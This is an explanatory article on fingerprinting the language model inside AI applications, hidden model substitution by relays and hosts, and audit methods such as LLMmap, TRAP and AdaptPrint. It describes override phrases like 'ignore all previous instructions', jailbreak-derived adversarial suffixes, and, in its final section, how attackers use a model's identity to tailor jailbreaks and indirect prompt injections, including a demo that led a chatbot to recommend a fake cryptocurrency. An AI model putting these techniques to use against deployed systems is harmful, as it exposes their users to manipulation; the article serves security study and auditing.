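# Identifying the Model Inside an AI Application: Fingerprinting, Hidden Substitution and Security Audits

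## What does it mean to identify the model inside an application?

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, with each piece depending on the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, and many more companies use them to build products such as chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. A user of these products sees a text box and an answer. The name of the model that generated the answer may appear in a menu or a company announcement, or it may not be disclosed.

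Model fingerprinting means using a language model's behaviour, rather than its label, to infer which model it is. Security researchers study it partly because an attacker who knows the model can pick an attack that works on it. A customer can also use the technique to check whether a seller is delivering the model it bills for.

### From the user to the developer

Fin, the customer-service chatbot of the software company Intercom, is a fairly well documented example. When a shopper asks about a refund, Intercom's software adds instructions that the shopper never sees, looks up relevant material, and sends both to a language model with the question. VentureBeat reported that Fin handled over two million conversations a week.

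The models behind Intercom's Fin have changed over time. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT powered the original Fin and Anthropic's Claude powered Fin 2. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* then described a move from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to Intercom's own model, Apex, for practically all English-language chat and email conversations. The same announcement describes Fin as a system of several models from its first day. *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (The Letter Two, 2026) reports that Intercom made Apex by further training an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) but did not disclose which one. A shopper who doesn't read Intercom's announcements has no reason to notice any of this.

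A company that does not run its own model has to rent one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the main routes. An application can call the model developer's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) or use the same model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. It can go through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models behind one interface, or rent an open-weight model from a specialised host such as Groq or Together AI. Requests on any of these routes can also pass through a gateway or relay, which forwards them. Most AI agents and developer kits let users switch routes by changing a single configuration variable.

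The relay is the easiest place for the model that answers a request to differ from the one named in the label. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the relay checks the caller's credential, chooses one of its operator's own accounts with an upstream provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, streams the response back and records the tokens for billing. The application's encrypted connection ends at the relay and a new one runs from there to the provider, so the full conversation is readable at the relay. Much of the literature calls a relay a router. In the narrower sense, a router is software that decides which of several models answers a request, and a relay may include one.

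The response returned to the application includes a field naming the model. Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) that the relay controls this field, along with the token count on which the bill may depend. If several intermediaries handle one request, the customer may be able to tell that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Shadow APIs, which resell access to a proprietary model on their own credentials without documenting the upstream route, are the least transparent version of this arrangement. But developers have ordinary reasons for using relays. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) mentions managing keys, cutting costs, falling back to another model when one fails, and using a single endpoint (the network address through which a particular host serves a particular model) to hide the differences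 between providers, which is part of what the customer is paying for.

The parties in the chain know different amounts about the model. The user knows the product's name and whatever the company chooses to disclose. The application company knows which model it requested and what instructions it added, but it has to trust the model name returned in the response. The relay's operator knows where it sent the request. The host knows which parameters it loaded and at what precision. A developer that hosts its own model knows most of this, but it sees the relay's account and may not see the application behind it. A developer that releases open weights may not know who is running them.

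Privacy documents add only a little information about the model. Companies publish lists of subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data for them. Zendesk, another customer-service platform, lists Fireworks.ai and Groq as subprocessors for generative AI services without naming a model. ChatBotKit, a chatbot platform, explains that model providers reached through an AI gateway are subprocessors of the gateway company, which puts them one contract further from the customer. These lists exist to show where data goes, so they need not record which model answered.

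### Several answers to "which model?"

Even someone with access to every company in the chain would have to decide what they were asking for. The question "which model is this?" has at least these answers:

| Part of the answer | Example | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Claude, Llama, Qwen | Developer |
| Exact version | Qwen3.8-27B as opposed to Qwen3.6-27B | Application company or host, from the developer's releases |
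| Base model (the existing model from which a product's own model was further trained) | The open-weight model under Apex | Company that did the further training |
| Quantization (storing parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost) | 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit parameters | Host |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls randomness; penalties on repeated words | Application company, or the host's defaults |
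| Reasoning setting | How much working the model generates before its answer | Application company |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's message | Application company, sometimes the host as well |
| Harness | The tools, instructions and control loop around the model | Application company |

Two services can share a model name but differ in most other respects, sometimes by a lot. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to six open-weight models at competing hosts, pinning each request to one host. On multi-step maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored anywhere from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts. Those were small probes, so the extremes are probably a bit noisy. In the larger benchmark runs, one deployment of the same model came close to the others on knowledge questions but did far worse on multi-step reasoning.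 Two endpoints that advertised the same quantization could also differ sharply in accuracy.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found something similar in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* using a very different test, which asked endpoints for random numbers and strings. They could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same named model. They attributed the differences to quantization and to kernels, the low-level code that does the arithmetic.

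None of this has to involve cheating. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) stress in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, that honest hosts choose their own temperatures, penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. They found that one model's own developer applied a fairly strong penalty on repeated words at its official endpoint. An auditor who downloaded the weights and ran them with plain settings would get text noticeably different from the output of the developer's service.

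At what point does variation become model substitution, that is, answering requests with a model other than the one named to the customer? When a host swaps in a different model altogether, the answer is easy. Zhang and colleagues write the general case as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here P is the distribution of responses from the named model, R is the distribution from the substitute, and ε is the share of requests that the substitute answers. If the substitute answers no requests, ε = 0, and if it answers all of them, ε = 1. Values in between mean partial substitution, where most responses a customer looks at come from the named model.

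Researchers disagree about which changes are acceptable when the weights are nominally the same. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit hosts, counts it as a violation if a host advertises a model at 16-bit precision but runs it at 8-bit. Mei and colleagues treat 8-bit and 4-bit copies as legitimate ways to serve a model. Zhang and colleagues leave temperature and reasoning effort out of their audit, arguing that a gateway that bills by the token makes no extra profit by changing them, though a customer who asked for careful reasoning and got a quick answer might still object. These positions are closer than they look, because each depends on what the seller promised. A seller who gives only a model name has promised very little about precision, settings or hidden instructions.

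### Asking, watermarking and fingerprinting

Asking a model what it is, the most obvious way to identify it, works less well than one would expect. A model has no special access to the model name recorded on its server, so it produces a name from its training or its system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that four reasoning models asked about their identity named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave the exact model name.

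Indirect questions are less reliable. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with identity questions wrapped in stories, puzzles and pictures. The share of conversations in which a model flatly gave a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It can also change a lot between releases, as it did from Kimi-K2.5 (61%) to Kimi-K2.6 (11%). The prompts were designed to trip the models up, so these are not error rates for plain questions. Krishna and Jain also accessed all the models through OpenRouter, so the "true" names they scored against were a reseller's labels.

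AI agents are no more reliable at naming their model when a server requires a name for entry. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested this with decoy servers that required a name from agents carrying out simulated cyberattacks. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired version of Claude at least once, and one agent running on Grok-4.6 sent 69 different strings in a single run. When the researchers told six of the models to use a fake name, the declared names became unreliable, but the agents' wording still helped to identify the models.

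Fingerprinting identifies a model from its behavior. In active fingerprinting, the investigator sends chosen prompts to the system and studies the answers. *LLMmap* (2024), an early method, borrowed the idea from network security, where an investigator identifies a machine's operating system from its replies to probes. In passive fingerprinting, the investigator only observes output they did not request. *Invisible Traces* (2025) combines the two for applications, using answers to probes together with ordinary responses. Pasquini and colleagues add a "blind" setting, in which the investigator cannot see the model's messages and has to work from their effects, such as the commands an agent runs on a server.

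The terms "active" and "passive" have no standard definitions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a fingerprint active if someone trained it into the model and passive if it is a quirk that someone discovered there. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counts trained-in triggers, watermarks and carefully chosen prompts all as active.

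A watermark is a signal that someone deliberately puts into a model or its output so that they can recognise it later. A fingerprint, as Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Reading Between the Lines*, comes from characteristics the model already has. Their paper focuses on developers who suspect that somebody is running an illicit copy of their model, and who can use fingerprinting on models already released, without retraining them. Fingerprinting matters even more to a customer who distrusts a reseller, because the customer cannot insert a watermark. However, Shao and colleagues note that methods that use only a model's output perform much worse than those that can inspect its parameters.

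Fingerprinting in the strict sense tries to identify which model is running, which is harder than what many customers need. A customer may only want to know whether an endpoint behaves like a reference model, meaning a trusted copy or official endpoint of the model they paid for. A mismatch does not reveal which model is running. Wu and colleagues warn that changed instructions, changed settings or cached responses can also cause a mismatch when no model has been substituted.

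### Who wants to know

People want to identify the model for different reasons. An attacker wants to know which model it is to choose an attack. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) observe in *AdaptPrint* that many existing attacks start from a disclosed model and exploit its particular weaknesses, and that hiding the model's name gives no protection against an attacker who can infer it.

A provider that charges for one model can increase its profit by secretly running a cheaper model, or the same model at lower precision. It need not do this on every request. *IMMACULATE* assumes a dishonest server that misbehaves on at least 10% of queries, and smaller shares would be harder to detect.

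Auditors and customers want to know whether the product matches its description. They include businesses checking their suppliers and model owners checking for licence breaches. One company can be on both sides, since a firm that runs a chatbot is a customer of its relay and a provider to its users. Operators may have legitimate reasons to keep the model's name private, such as easier upgrades and less exposure to attacks tailored to one model.

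One way fingerprinting could undermine transparency or an audit is by revealing to an outsider the name of a model that the operator had kept secret. The probes that let a customer check a supplier work equally well for someone planning an attack.

A test can also pass a substituted model, giving the customer false assurance. Mei and colleagues tried their audit on an endpoint that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. When the older model came from its developer's own platform and gave long answers at default settings, the audit caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. A substitute can also be deliberately disguised. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

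A test can also wrongly flag an honest host. In Mei and colleagues' study, one host documented that it added its own system prompt, yet the audit flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. When the researchers did not count repetition penalties as a legitimate setting, the short-answer audit also flagged the model developer's own endpoint in about 27% of trials.

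## How can a few prompts reveal which model is running?

Different language models answer the same question in different words, and some of those differences persist whatever instructions an application gives the model. Active fingerprinting finds questions that reveal these differences, then compares the answers with a stored collection from known models. *LLMmap*, posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, uses eight questions and is a baseline for much of the later work.

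### Choosing the questions

LLMmap assumes an investigator who can type into an application and read the reply, and nothing more. In between sits everything the company has added: a system prompt, sampling settings, perhaps a step that retrieves documents or an instruction to reason step by step. Write v and v′ for two models, s and s′ for two such setups, and d for a measure of how different two replies are. For a question q, *LLMmap* sets two conditions:

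- The average of d(v(q), v′(q)) over pairs of models should be large, so that different models give different answers.
- The average of d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q))) over pairs of setups should be small, so that one model gives much the same answer wherever it runs.

Many ordinary questions fail one of these requirements. Li and colleagues give two examples. The same model will write a romantic poem differently each time, and most models give the same answer when asked who won a Nobel Prize.

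The LLMmap researchers used the two conditions as a guide and did not try to solve them directly. They collected about 50 promising questions, some handwritten and some generated with ChatGPT, and ran a greedy search. The search starts with no questions, adds whichever one most improves identification, and repeats. It ended with these eight, in order of effectiveness:

| | Question | What the answer gives away |
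|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who created you? (with an override) | A company name, often the wrong one |
| 2 | How to build a bomb | The wording of the refusal |
| 3 | The size of the training dataset | A figure that the model usually makes up |
| 4 | True or false: climate change is a pressing issue | How the model phrases an uncontroversial opinion |
| 5 | The data cutoff date | A date, sometimes the right one |
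| 6 | Which language model are you exactly? (with an override) | A model name, often the wrong one |
| 7 | A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish | The language of the reply |
| 8 | Is 9/11 real? (with an override) | The phrasing of a careful answer |

The override is a string of stray brackets followed by an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. It comes from prompt injection, a family of attacks that use text to make a model abandon its operator's task. Adding the override to the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%, because that answer depends heavily on the system prompt. It helped little with harmful requests, because a model that has learned to refuse them does so under almost any system prompt. The form of the refusal also differs between models. For example, Mixtral-8x7B, unlike GPT-4o, tends to restate the harmful task in its answer.

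A string of random characters separates few models on its own, but *LLMmap* found that such weak questions can still help in combination, since they may distinguish one or two models that stronger questions can't. A follow-up, *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025), replaced the greedy search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program picks from 50 questions that Llama 3.3 70B generated, and gets a larger reward for high accuracy with few questions.

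### Why a wrong name is still useful

Two of the eight questions ask the model what it is, although models often get this wrong. In *LLMmap*, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this self-identification confusion and distinguishes it from mistakes about who made the model or what it can do. The usual explanation is that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, and that text includes the older models' names.

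Only one model in LLMmap's tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version when asked. An operator can also change the answer with one line in the system prompt. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo that they were Claude, made by Anthropic, and both models then identified themselves as Claude.

Even a wrong answer can be a good fingerprint, though, because a model that gets its name wrong tends to repeat the mistake. Phi-3-mini, for example, can be distinguished from the larger Phi-3-medium partly because it identifies itself as GPT-4, while Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi. The investigator only needs to have seen the same model give that name before.

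### From eight answers to a name

LLMmap turns the answers into numbers before comparing them. An embedding model, a separate neural network that gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, converts each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. LLMmap joins each question's list to its answer's and compresses the pair to 384 numbers. Including the question helps it cope with paraphrased questions. A small transformer, the type of network also used in language models, then merges the eight compressed lists into one list of 384 numbers, which serves as the signature. The whole network has about 8 million trainable parameters and runs on an ordinary computer.

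The signature leads to a name in one of two ways. The closed-set version has one output for each of the 42 models it knows and picks the highest. The open-set version keeps a database of signatures and looks for the closest, using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and w:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The database lets anyone add a new model without retraining the network. They ask the model the eight questions under several setups, average the signatures and store the average under the model's name. *LLMmap* borrows this arrangement from Nmap, a network scanner whose users contribute fingerprints of operating systems.

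Here is a small example with invented models and invented distances. The database holds four signatures, and the investigator probes three applications:

| Stored signature | Application 1 | Application 2 | Application 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | **0.08** | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Birch 3.0 | 0.55 | **0.14** | **0.44** |
| Birch 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Cedar 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Application 1 clearly matches Alder 2. For application 2, the nearest signature is Birch 3.0, but Birch 3.1 is only 0.01 further away, so the investigator can be fairly confident about the family, but the version is a guess. Application 3 runs a model called Dogwood, which is not in the database. The method still returns "Birch 3.0" because it always picks the nearest signature.

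If the investigator rejects any match with a distance above 0.30, application 3 is labelled unknown and the other two keep their matches. The LLMmap researchers tried a single cut-off like this and found it unreliable, because the typical smallest distance varied a lot from model to model. They instead trained a second classifier on six summary statistics of all the distances, such as their minimum and variance. On ten newer models, this classifier was right 82.3% of the time about whether the database contained the model.

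Half of the cases in that test were unknown models, which makes the result look a little better than it is. Suppose an investigator probes 1,000 applications, 50 of them running a model missing from the database, and the classifier is equally likely to misjudge known and unknown models. It would flag about 41 of the 50 as unknown, along with about 168 of the other 950, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

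Li and colleagues return no name if the gap between the best and second-best candidates is too small. In the example, a minimum gap of 0.05 would reject application 3, but also application 2, whose model is in the database. In their tests, a stricter minimum gap likewise rejected more unknown models but also more correct answers. Neither rule deals well with a new release that closely resembles an old one. If an application ran Alder 2.1, which is missing from the database, its signature might lie 0.10 from Alder 2 and far from everything else, and both rules would accept it as Alder 2.

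### Making the fingerprint survive the application

A network trained only on plain answers would probably fail to identify the model behind a chatbot instructed to act as a museum guide. LLMmap therefore trains its network on simulated applications. The researchers assembled 60 system prompts, a range of temperatures and repetition penalties, six templates for retrieval and six for step-by-step reasoning. They ran each of the 42 models under 75 random combinations of these settings and recorded the answers to the eight questions.

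For the closed-set version, the network learns to name the model from the recorded answers. For the open-set version, it trains on pairs of answer sets. If both sets came from the same model, training moves their signatures closer together, even if one application was a banking assistant and the other a fitness coach. Otherwise, it moves them apart. After enough pairs, the signature depends less on the application and more on the model.

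The test used different applications from the training. The researchers split the system prompts, templates and settings in half, so that no system prompt or template from training appeared again (temperature zero was the one setting they allowed in both). Averaged over ten training runs, *LLMmap* reports these results with all eight questions:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick from 42 models, all seen in training | 95.3% |
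| Find the nearest signature, all models seen in training | 91.1% |
| Find the nearest signature for a model left out of training but added to the database | 81.3% |

The closed-set version reached about 90% accuracy with only the first three questions, and accuracy levelled off after eight. Accuracy was 90% or better for 41 of the 42 models. The exception was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because the network confused it with closely related models such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version that another company had trained further.

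The headline figure of over 95% is for the easiest task. The researchers say the main use of such a tool is the third task, in which people keep adding new models to the database after training has finished. A separate trial on ten newer models gave nearly the same figure, 81.7%. LLMmap scored 82.0% on models from entirely new families and 81.4% on models from families it had already seen, so familiarity made little difference. When a family is familiar, the database also contains more related models that LLMmap can confuse with the target, which may cancel out any benefit.

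The researchers ran all of these tests in simulations they controlled, using models from 2024 or earlier. The eight questions are also fairly conspicuous, because some cover topics, such as bombs, that customers rarely raise with a shopping assistant. But the method doesn't require them. When the researchers trained the network on 30 everyday requests, such as recommending a film or comparing two kinds of car, it still reached about 90% accuracy.

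### Checking one name instead of searching many

LLMmap identifies which of a set of candidate models an application is running. A developer who suspects that a company is running its model without permission has the narrower task of checking for that one model. *FLIPS* (2026), a later fingerprinting paper, calls methods for this narrower task targeted, because they use prompts made for one particular model. A targeted test can return "no", which a nearest-match search without a rejection rule can't do.

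TRAP is an early example. Gubri and colleagues first tried asking models for a random four-digit string and collecting 10,000 answers. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B always produced 1234, so the answer could not tell them apart. Llama-2-13B-chat always produced 4529, which was more promising, but it gave a different number when the researchers changed the system prompt.

They added a suffix, a string of apparently meaningless tokens, after the request. A search algorithm, which other researchers had developed to break models' safety training, swaps tokens in the suffix over 1,500 rounds. It keeps changes that make the target model more likely to produce a number chosen in advance, such as 3142. For other models, the suffix is just junk after a request for a random number, so they should produce 3142 about once in 10,000 tries.

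Without restrictions, the search sometimes includes the target number in the suffix itself. One suffix that contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII" led an unrelated model to answer 4713 consistently. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 number-related words from the suffixes, which cut the false positive rate for Llama-2-7B-chat from 3.82% to 0.13%.

With four-digit targets and a single question, TRAP recognised Llama-2-7B-chat 95.2% of the time, Vicuna-7B 97.0% and Guanaco-7B 100%. The false positive rate was at most 0.2%. A model is less likely to produce a longer number by chance, but it is also harder to make the model produce one. With five digits, the detection rate for Llama-2-7B-chat fell to 76.8%. TRAP was very good at distinguishing closely related models, which is difficult for LLMmap. When a suffix worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of a model, the 13-billion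 version never produced the target number.

TRAP works well at ordinary temperatures but fails under some system prompts, and a filter that detects gibberish could block its suffix. Building the suffix also requires the target model's parameters, so a customer who wants to check whether a reseller is serving a proprietary model can't build one, although the model's developer can. Customers have to use other methods, such as statistical tests that compare the reseller's outputs with those of the official endpoint.

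Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, ask a looser question: does the suspect model descend from a given base model? Their method, LLMPrint, is meant to give a positive answer for a fine-tuned or quantized copy, where TRAP looks for an exact match. Each of its roughly 300 prompts asks for a random word and ends with an optimised suffix. The suffix makes the base model slightly prefer one particular token over another as its first word. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores the model gives the two tokens, the search for a suffix minimises

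−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻|

plus a penalty if any other tokens become too likely. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards a preference for the chosen token, and the second keeps the preference small. A small preference is useful because an unrelated model has no particular reason to share it, whereas almost any model might share a strong one. The penalty keeps the contest between the two tokens, which helps the preference survive later changes to the model.

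The test then counts how many of the preferences the suspect shares. Some agreement happens by chance, so Hu and colleagues measure agreement on models known to be unrelated and set the threshold at μ + zσ, where μ is the average agreement, σ is now its standard deviation and z is a chosen margin. In an invented example, if unrelated models agreed on 55% of prompts on average with a standard deviation of 4 points, z = 3 would put the threshold at 67%.

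Hu and colleagues tried this on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized models from five families. From text alone, LLMPrint recognised between 87% and 96% of the further-trained models, depending on the family, and between 81% and 98% of the quantized ones, with false positives never above 1.5%. Most of the models it missed had also lost a lot of general ability during the later changes. Without access to token probabilities, the researchers had to send each prompt 100 times, or 30,000 requests in all, and preparing the prompts for one 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on a single graphics card. Someone who knows the exact prompts can retrain a stolen model to escape the test.

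The same study ran the two older methods on descendants of Llama-3-8B. TRAP caught 60% of the further-trained descendants but also flagged 50% of unrelated models. LLMmap caught 79% with 8% false positives, but on quantized models it caught only 33% with 56% false positives. Neither method was built to test descent, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so these figures deserve some caution. TRAP would be expected to miss some fine-tuned models, but its false positives are harder to explain, because almost no unrelated models produced the preset number in TRAP's own tests. The way Hu and colleagues adapted the method may be partly responsible.

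### Fitting the questions to the service

Another problem with fixed questions is that many services would not answer them. Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight questions through two common safety filters. One flagged three of them as prompt injection, and the other flagged four as attempts to get around the model's safety training. A third filter, which checked whether questions were relevant to the service, rejected 133 of 144 question-assistant pairs.

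An alternative, AdaptPrint, first has a separate language model write an ordinary question in the service's own field, such as a medical question for a medical assistant or a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The question should lead to a single line of reasoning, so that the answer doesn't vary too much, but leave room for each model's own wording. The relevance filter flagged only 3 of 54 such questions as off-topic.

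AdaptPrint then makes three comparisons between the service and a list of candidate models:

1. The candidates answer the same opening question.
2. The candidates receive the first part of the service's answer and continue it. AdaptPrint compares each continuation with what the service actually wrote, using three different cutting points and keeping the best two scores.
3. A language model reads the service's answer and writes a follow-up question. The service and the candidates all answer it, with the earlier exchange in front of them.

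The follow-up question is the only prompt that depends on an earlier answer. The second comparison also uses that answer, but it sends nothing new to the service.

The method reuses the application's answers because a hidden system prompt can change how a model writes. Suppose an operator's instructions make a coding assistant reply in terse numbered steps. The candidate models have only a bland system prompt, so even the right one will answer the opening question differently. If they are given the first half of the terse reply, they will tend to continue in the same style, which makes the differences between models easier to see. In a preliminary check on four open-weight models, Li and colleagues found that each model generally assigned the highest probability to answers it had written itself.

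AdaptPrint scores a comparison by giving equal weight to similarity of meaning, which it measures with embeddings, and similarity of wording. For wording, it divides the number of short word sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This lowers the scores of long-winded models. The model with the worst results, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, often wrote much longer answers than the service had, and an adjustment for length let AdaptPrint identify it in 13 of 18 cases. But applying the same adjustment to every model lowered overall accuracy to 32.4%.

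Li and colleagues tested 12 models behind 18 different system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. Using three opening questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and in the top five 92.1% of the time. LLMmap ranked it first 36.6% of the time, far below 95%, partly because it had reference fingerprints from only one general system prompt, although its design relies on averaging over many. When the researchers gave it fingerprints from all the other system prompts and cut the candidates to 12, its score rose to 57.4%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint with the same 12 candidates.

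The first two comparisons together reached 73.6% accuracy, and a follow-up question chosen in response to an answer raised it to 80.6%. Asking more opening questions mattered at least as much. With one opening question, accuracy was between 56% and 66%, depending on the question, and with two it averaged 75.5%.

AdaptPrint is also cheap, at about $0.044 per service, most of which presumably goes on querying the candidates. It sends the service six ordinary-looking questions. The candidates included recent models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4, but no Claude model and none of OpenAI's or Google's flagships, so its accuracy among the largest proprietary models is still unknown. Outside the simulations, Li and colleagues report a single case, in which AdaptPrint correctly identified GPT-4o-mini as the model behind a public Python chatbot that disclosed which model it used.

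### Fine-tuning, retrieval and shared work

Companies often train a model further before they deploy it, as Intercom did for Apex. The effect on the fingerprint depends on how widely the training changes the model's behaviour. *LLMmap* compared five modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The version closest to the original had been trained to stop refusing harmful requests, which left its other answers largely unchanged. The furthest was UltraMedical, which had been trained on medical data. LLMmap's questions check, among other things, who a model says developed it and how it words a refusal. UltraMedical had begun to say that OpenAI developed it, and it still refused to explain how to build a bomb, but in different words.

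A fingerprint of a fine-tuned model can point to its base model, to another relative or to no particular model. AdaptPrint ranked the base model first in 8 of 12 trials and in the top five in 11, but those trials involved only two fine-tuned models, each under six sampling settings. Identifying the base model would be enough for someone checking a licence, but not for a customer who wants to know whether the supplier has changed its fine-tuned version.

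Some newer methods look for traces that fine-tuning is less likely to erase. Shao and colleagues ask a model to complete a piece of code, replace three words of the prompt with similar ones, and measure how the answer changes. They expect related models to react similarly to small changes even if their answers now differ. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *SetPrint*. They compare each change with the average change for the same model, then match the changes that the same edit causes in the two models being compared. They report better results than earlier methods of this kind on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models and configurations that covers fine-tuning, merging, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and retrieval.

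Retrieval puts text from documents into the prompt, and an answer that mostly repeats a document contains less of the model's own wording. LLMmap's simulations included retrieval, but 80% of the setups had neither retrieval nor step-by-step reasoning, so the average accuracy is weak evidence for how well it works on applications that depend on retrieval. The retrieved passages were also random entries from a question-answering dataset, while a real system would fetch passages related to the question. AdaptPrint did reasonably well with retrieval, identifying at least 8 of the 12 models with each of the two retrieval prompts that Li and colleagues tried.

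Services that use several models are the hardest case, because all these methods assume that the answers they combine came from one model. A router might send LLMmap's question about bombs to a small safety model, its greeting to a cheap general model and its question about training data to a third, and the combined signature would match none of them. *LLMmap* tested a defence that had a similar effect. The defence replaced any answer that mentioned a model or company name, or contained a typical refusal, with an answer from a randomly chosen model, and accuracy fell by more than 50%. An investigator who knew about the defence could recover most of the lost accuracy by avoiding questions that triggered it.

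Routing is somewhat less of a problem for AdaptPrint because each opening question and its follow-up are on the same topic, so a router that sorts requests by topic will probably send both to the same model. They may still go to different models if the router sorts by cost or current load, or picks at random for a small share of requests. Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

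## What can an attacker do with the model's identity?

Attacks on computer systems usually begin with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about the target. Someone who learns that a server runs an old version of an operating system can look up that version's known flaws instead of guessing. *LLMmap* applies the same reasoning to language models. The argument has four steps:

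1. The attacker finds out which version of which model the application runs.
2. They look up weaknesses that other people have found in that version, such as "glitch tokens", unusual strings that make a particular model behave erratically.
3. They prepare an attack on a copy of the model, away from the application.
4. They use the finished attack on the application.

The attack might be a jailbreak, which gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, or a prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

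Most of the expected benefit comes from the third step. If the model is open-weight, the attacker can download its parameters and search automatically for text that makes it misbehave. If it is closed, they can only practise on the developer's official API, which doesn't expose the parameters, or on an open-weight model that they hope is similar. Either way, the application's operator sees only the fingerprinting questions and the final attack. Developers set rate limits on their official APIs and suspend accounts for misuse, so *LLMmap*'s claim that these APIs typically don't limit the number of prompts is a bit optimistic.

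The LLMmap paper demonstrates the approach once, on a local installation of HuggingChat. This open-source chat program can search the web, and the researchers ran it with Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct. LLMmap identified the model correctly on its first guess. The researchers then generated an injection on their own copy of the model and put it in a simulated web page. When the application retrieved the page, it recommended a made-up cryptocurrency to the user. The steps can therefore work together, at least for one small model from 2024. But the researchers didn't try an untailored injection on the same application, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the fingerprinting helped. Their claim that tailored injections succeed far more often rests on other studies.

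An attacker with a copy of the model also usually lacks the application's system prompt, tools and safety filters, and the company may have trained the model further. *One Leak Away* (2025) proposes a way to prepare attacks on an open-weight base model so that they are more likely to work on fine-tuned versions of it, which would make even the base model's name useful to an attacker.

Further training can also make that name misleading. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports tests of GCG, a method that uses a model's parameters to search for a harmful suffix. Suffixes prepared on Llama 3 8B succeeded 70% of the time on that model, but 0%, 7% and 0% on three versions trained to resist jailbreaks.

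### Do attacks carry over to other models?

If an attack works equally well on every model, the attacker gains nothing by identifying the target. An attack "transfers" when it works on a model other than the one it was prepared on. To measure the benefit of identification, one would compare how well attacks prepared on the target model and attacks prepared on other models work against that target. Most studies instead try one set of attacks on several targets, so their results also depend on how easy each target is to attack.

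Early results suggested that attacks transferred easily between models. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a set of suffixes that transferred to closed models, succeeding 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Later results vary a lot. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), the success rate of a GCG-based injection fell from 58.6% to 5.55% when transferred to Llama 3.1. The success rate of the paper's own method, designed to transfer, fell from 71.6% to 44.4%.

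The GCG suffixes from Llama 3 did about as well on Qwen 2.5 (72%) as on Llama 3, but much worse on Phi 4 Mini (29%). *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* also introduces a method that doesn't target any particular model, which succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on all six models tested, including the hardened ones. Hiding the model's name would not help against such an attack. These comparisons come from researchers presenting a new attack, so they may not have got the best out of the older methods.

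Preparing an attack on the right model doesn't guarantee success either. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), an adversarial suffix can fail on the request it was meant for but work on other requests to the same model. Attacks on a model's internal representations seem to be much more specific to one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that they didn't transfer between language models, while text attacks can. Someone who can only type into an application couldn't use these representation attacks.

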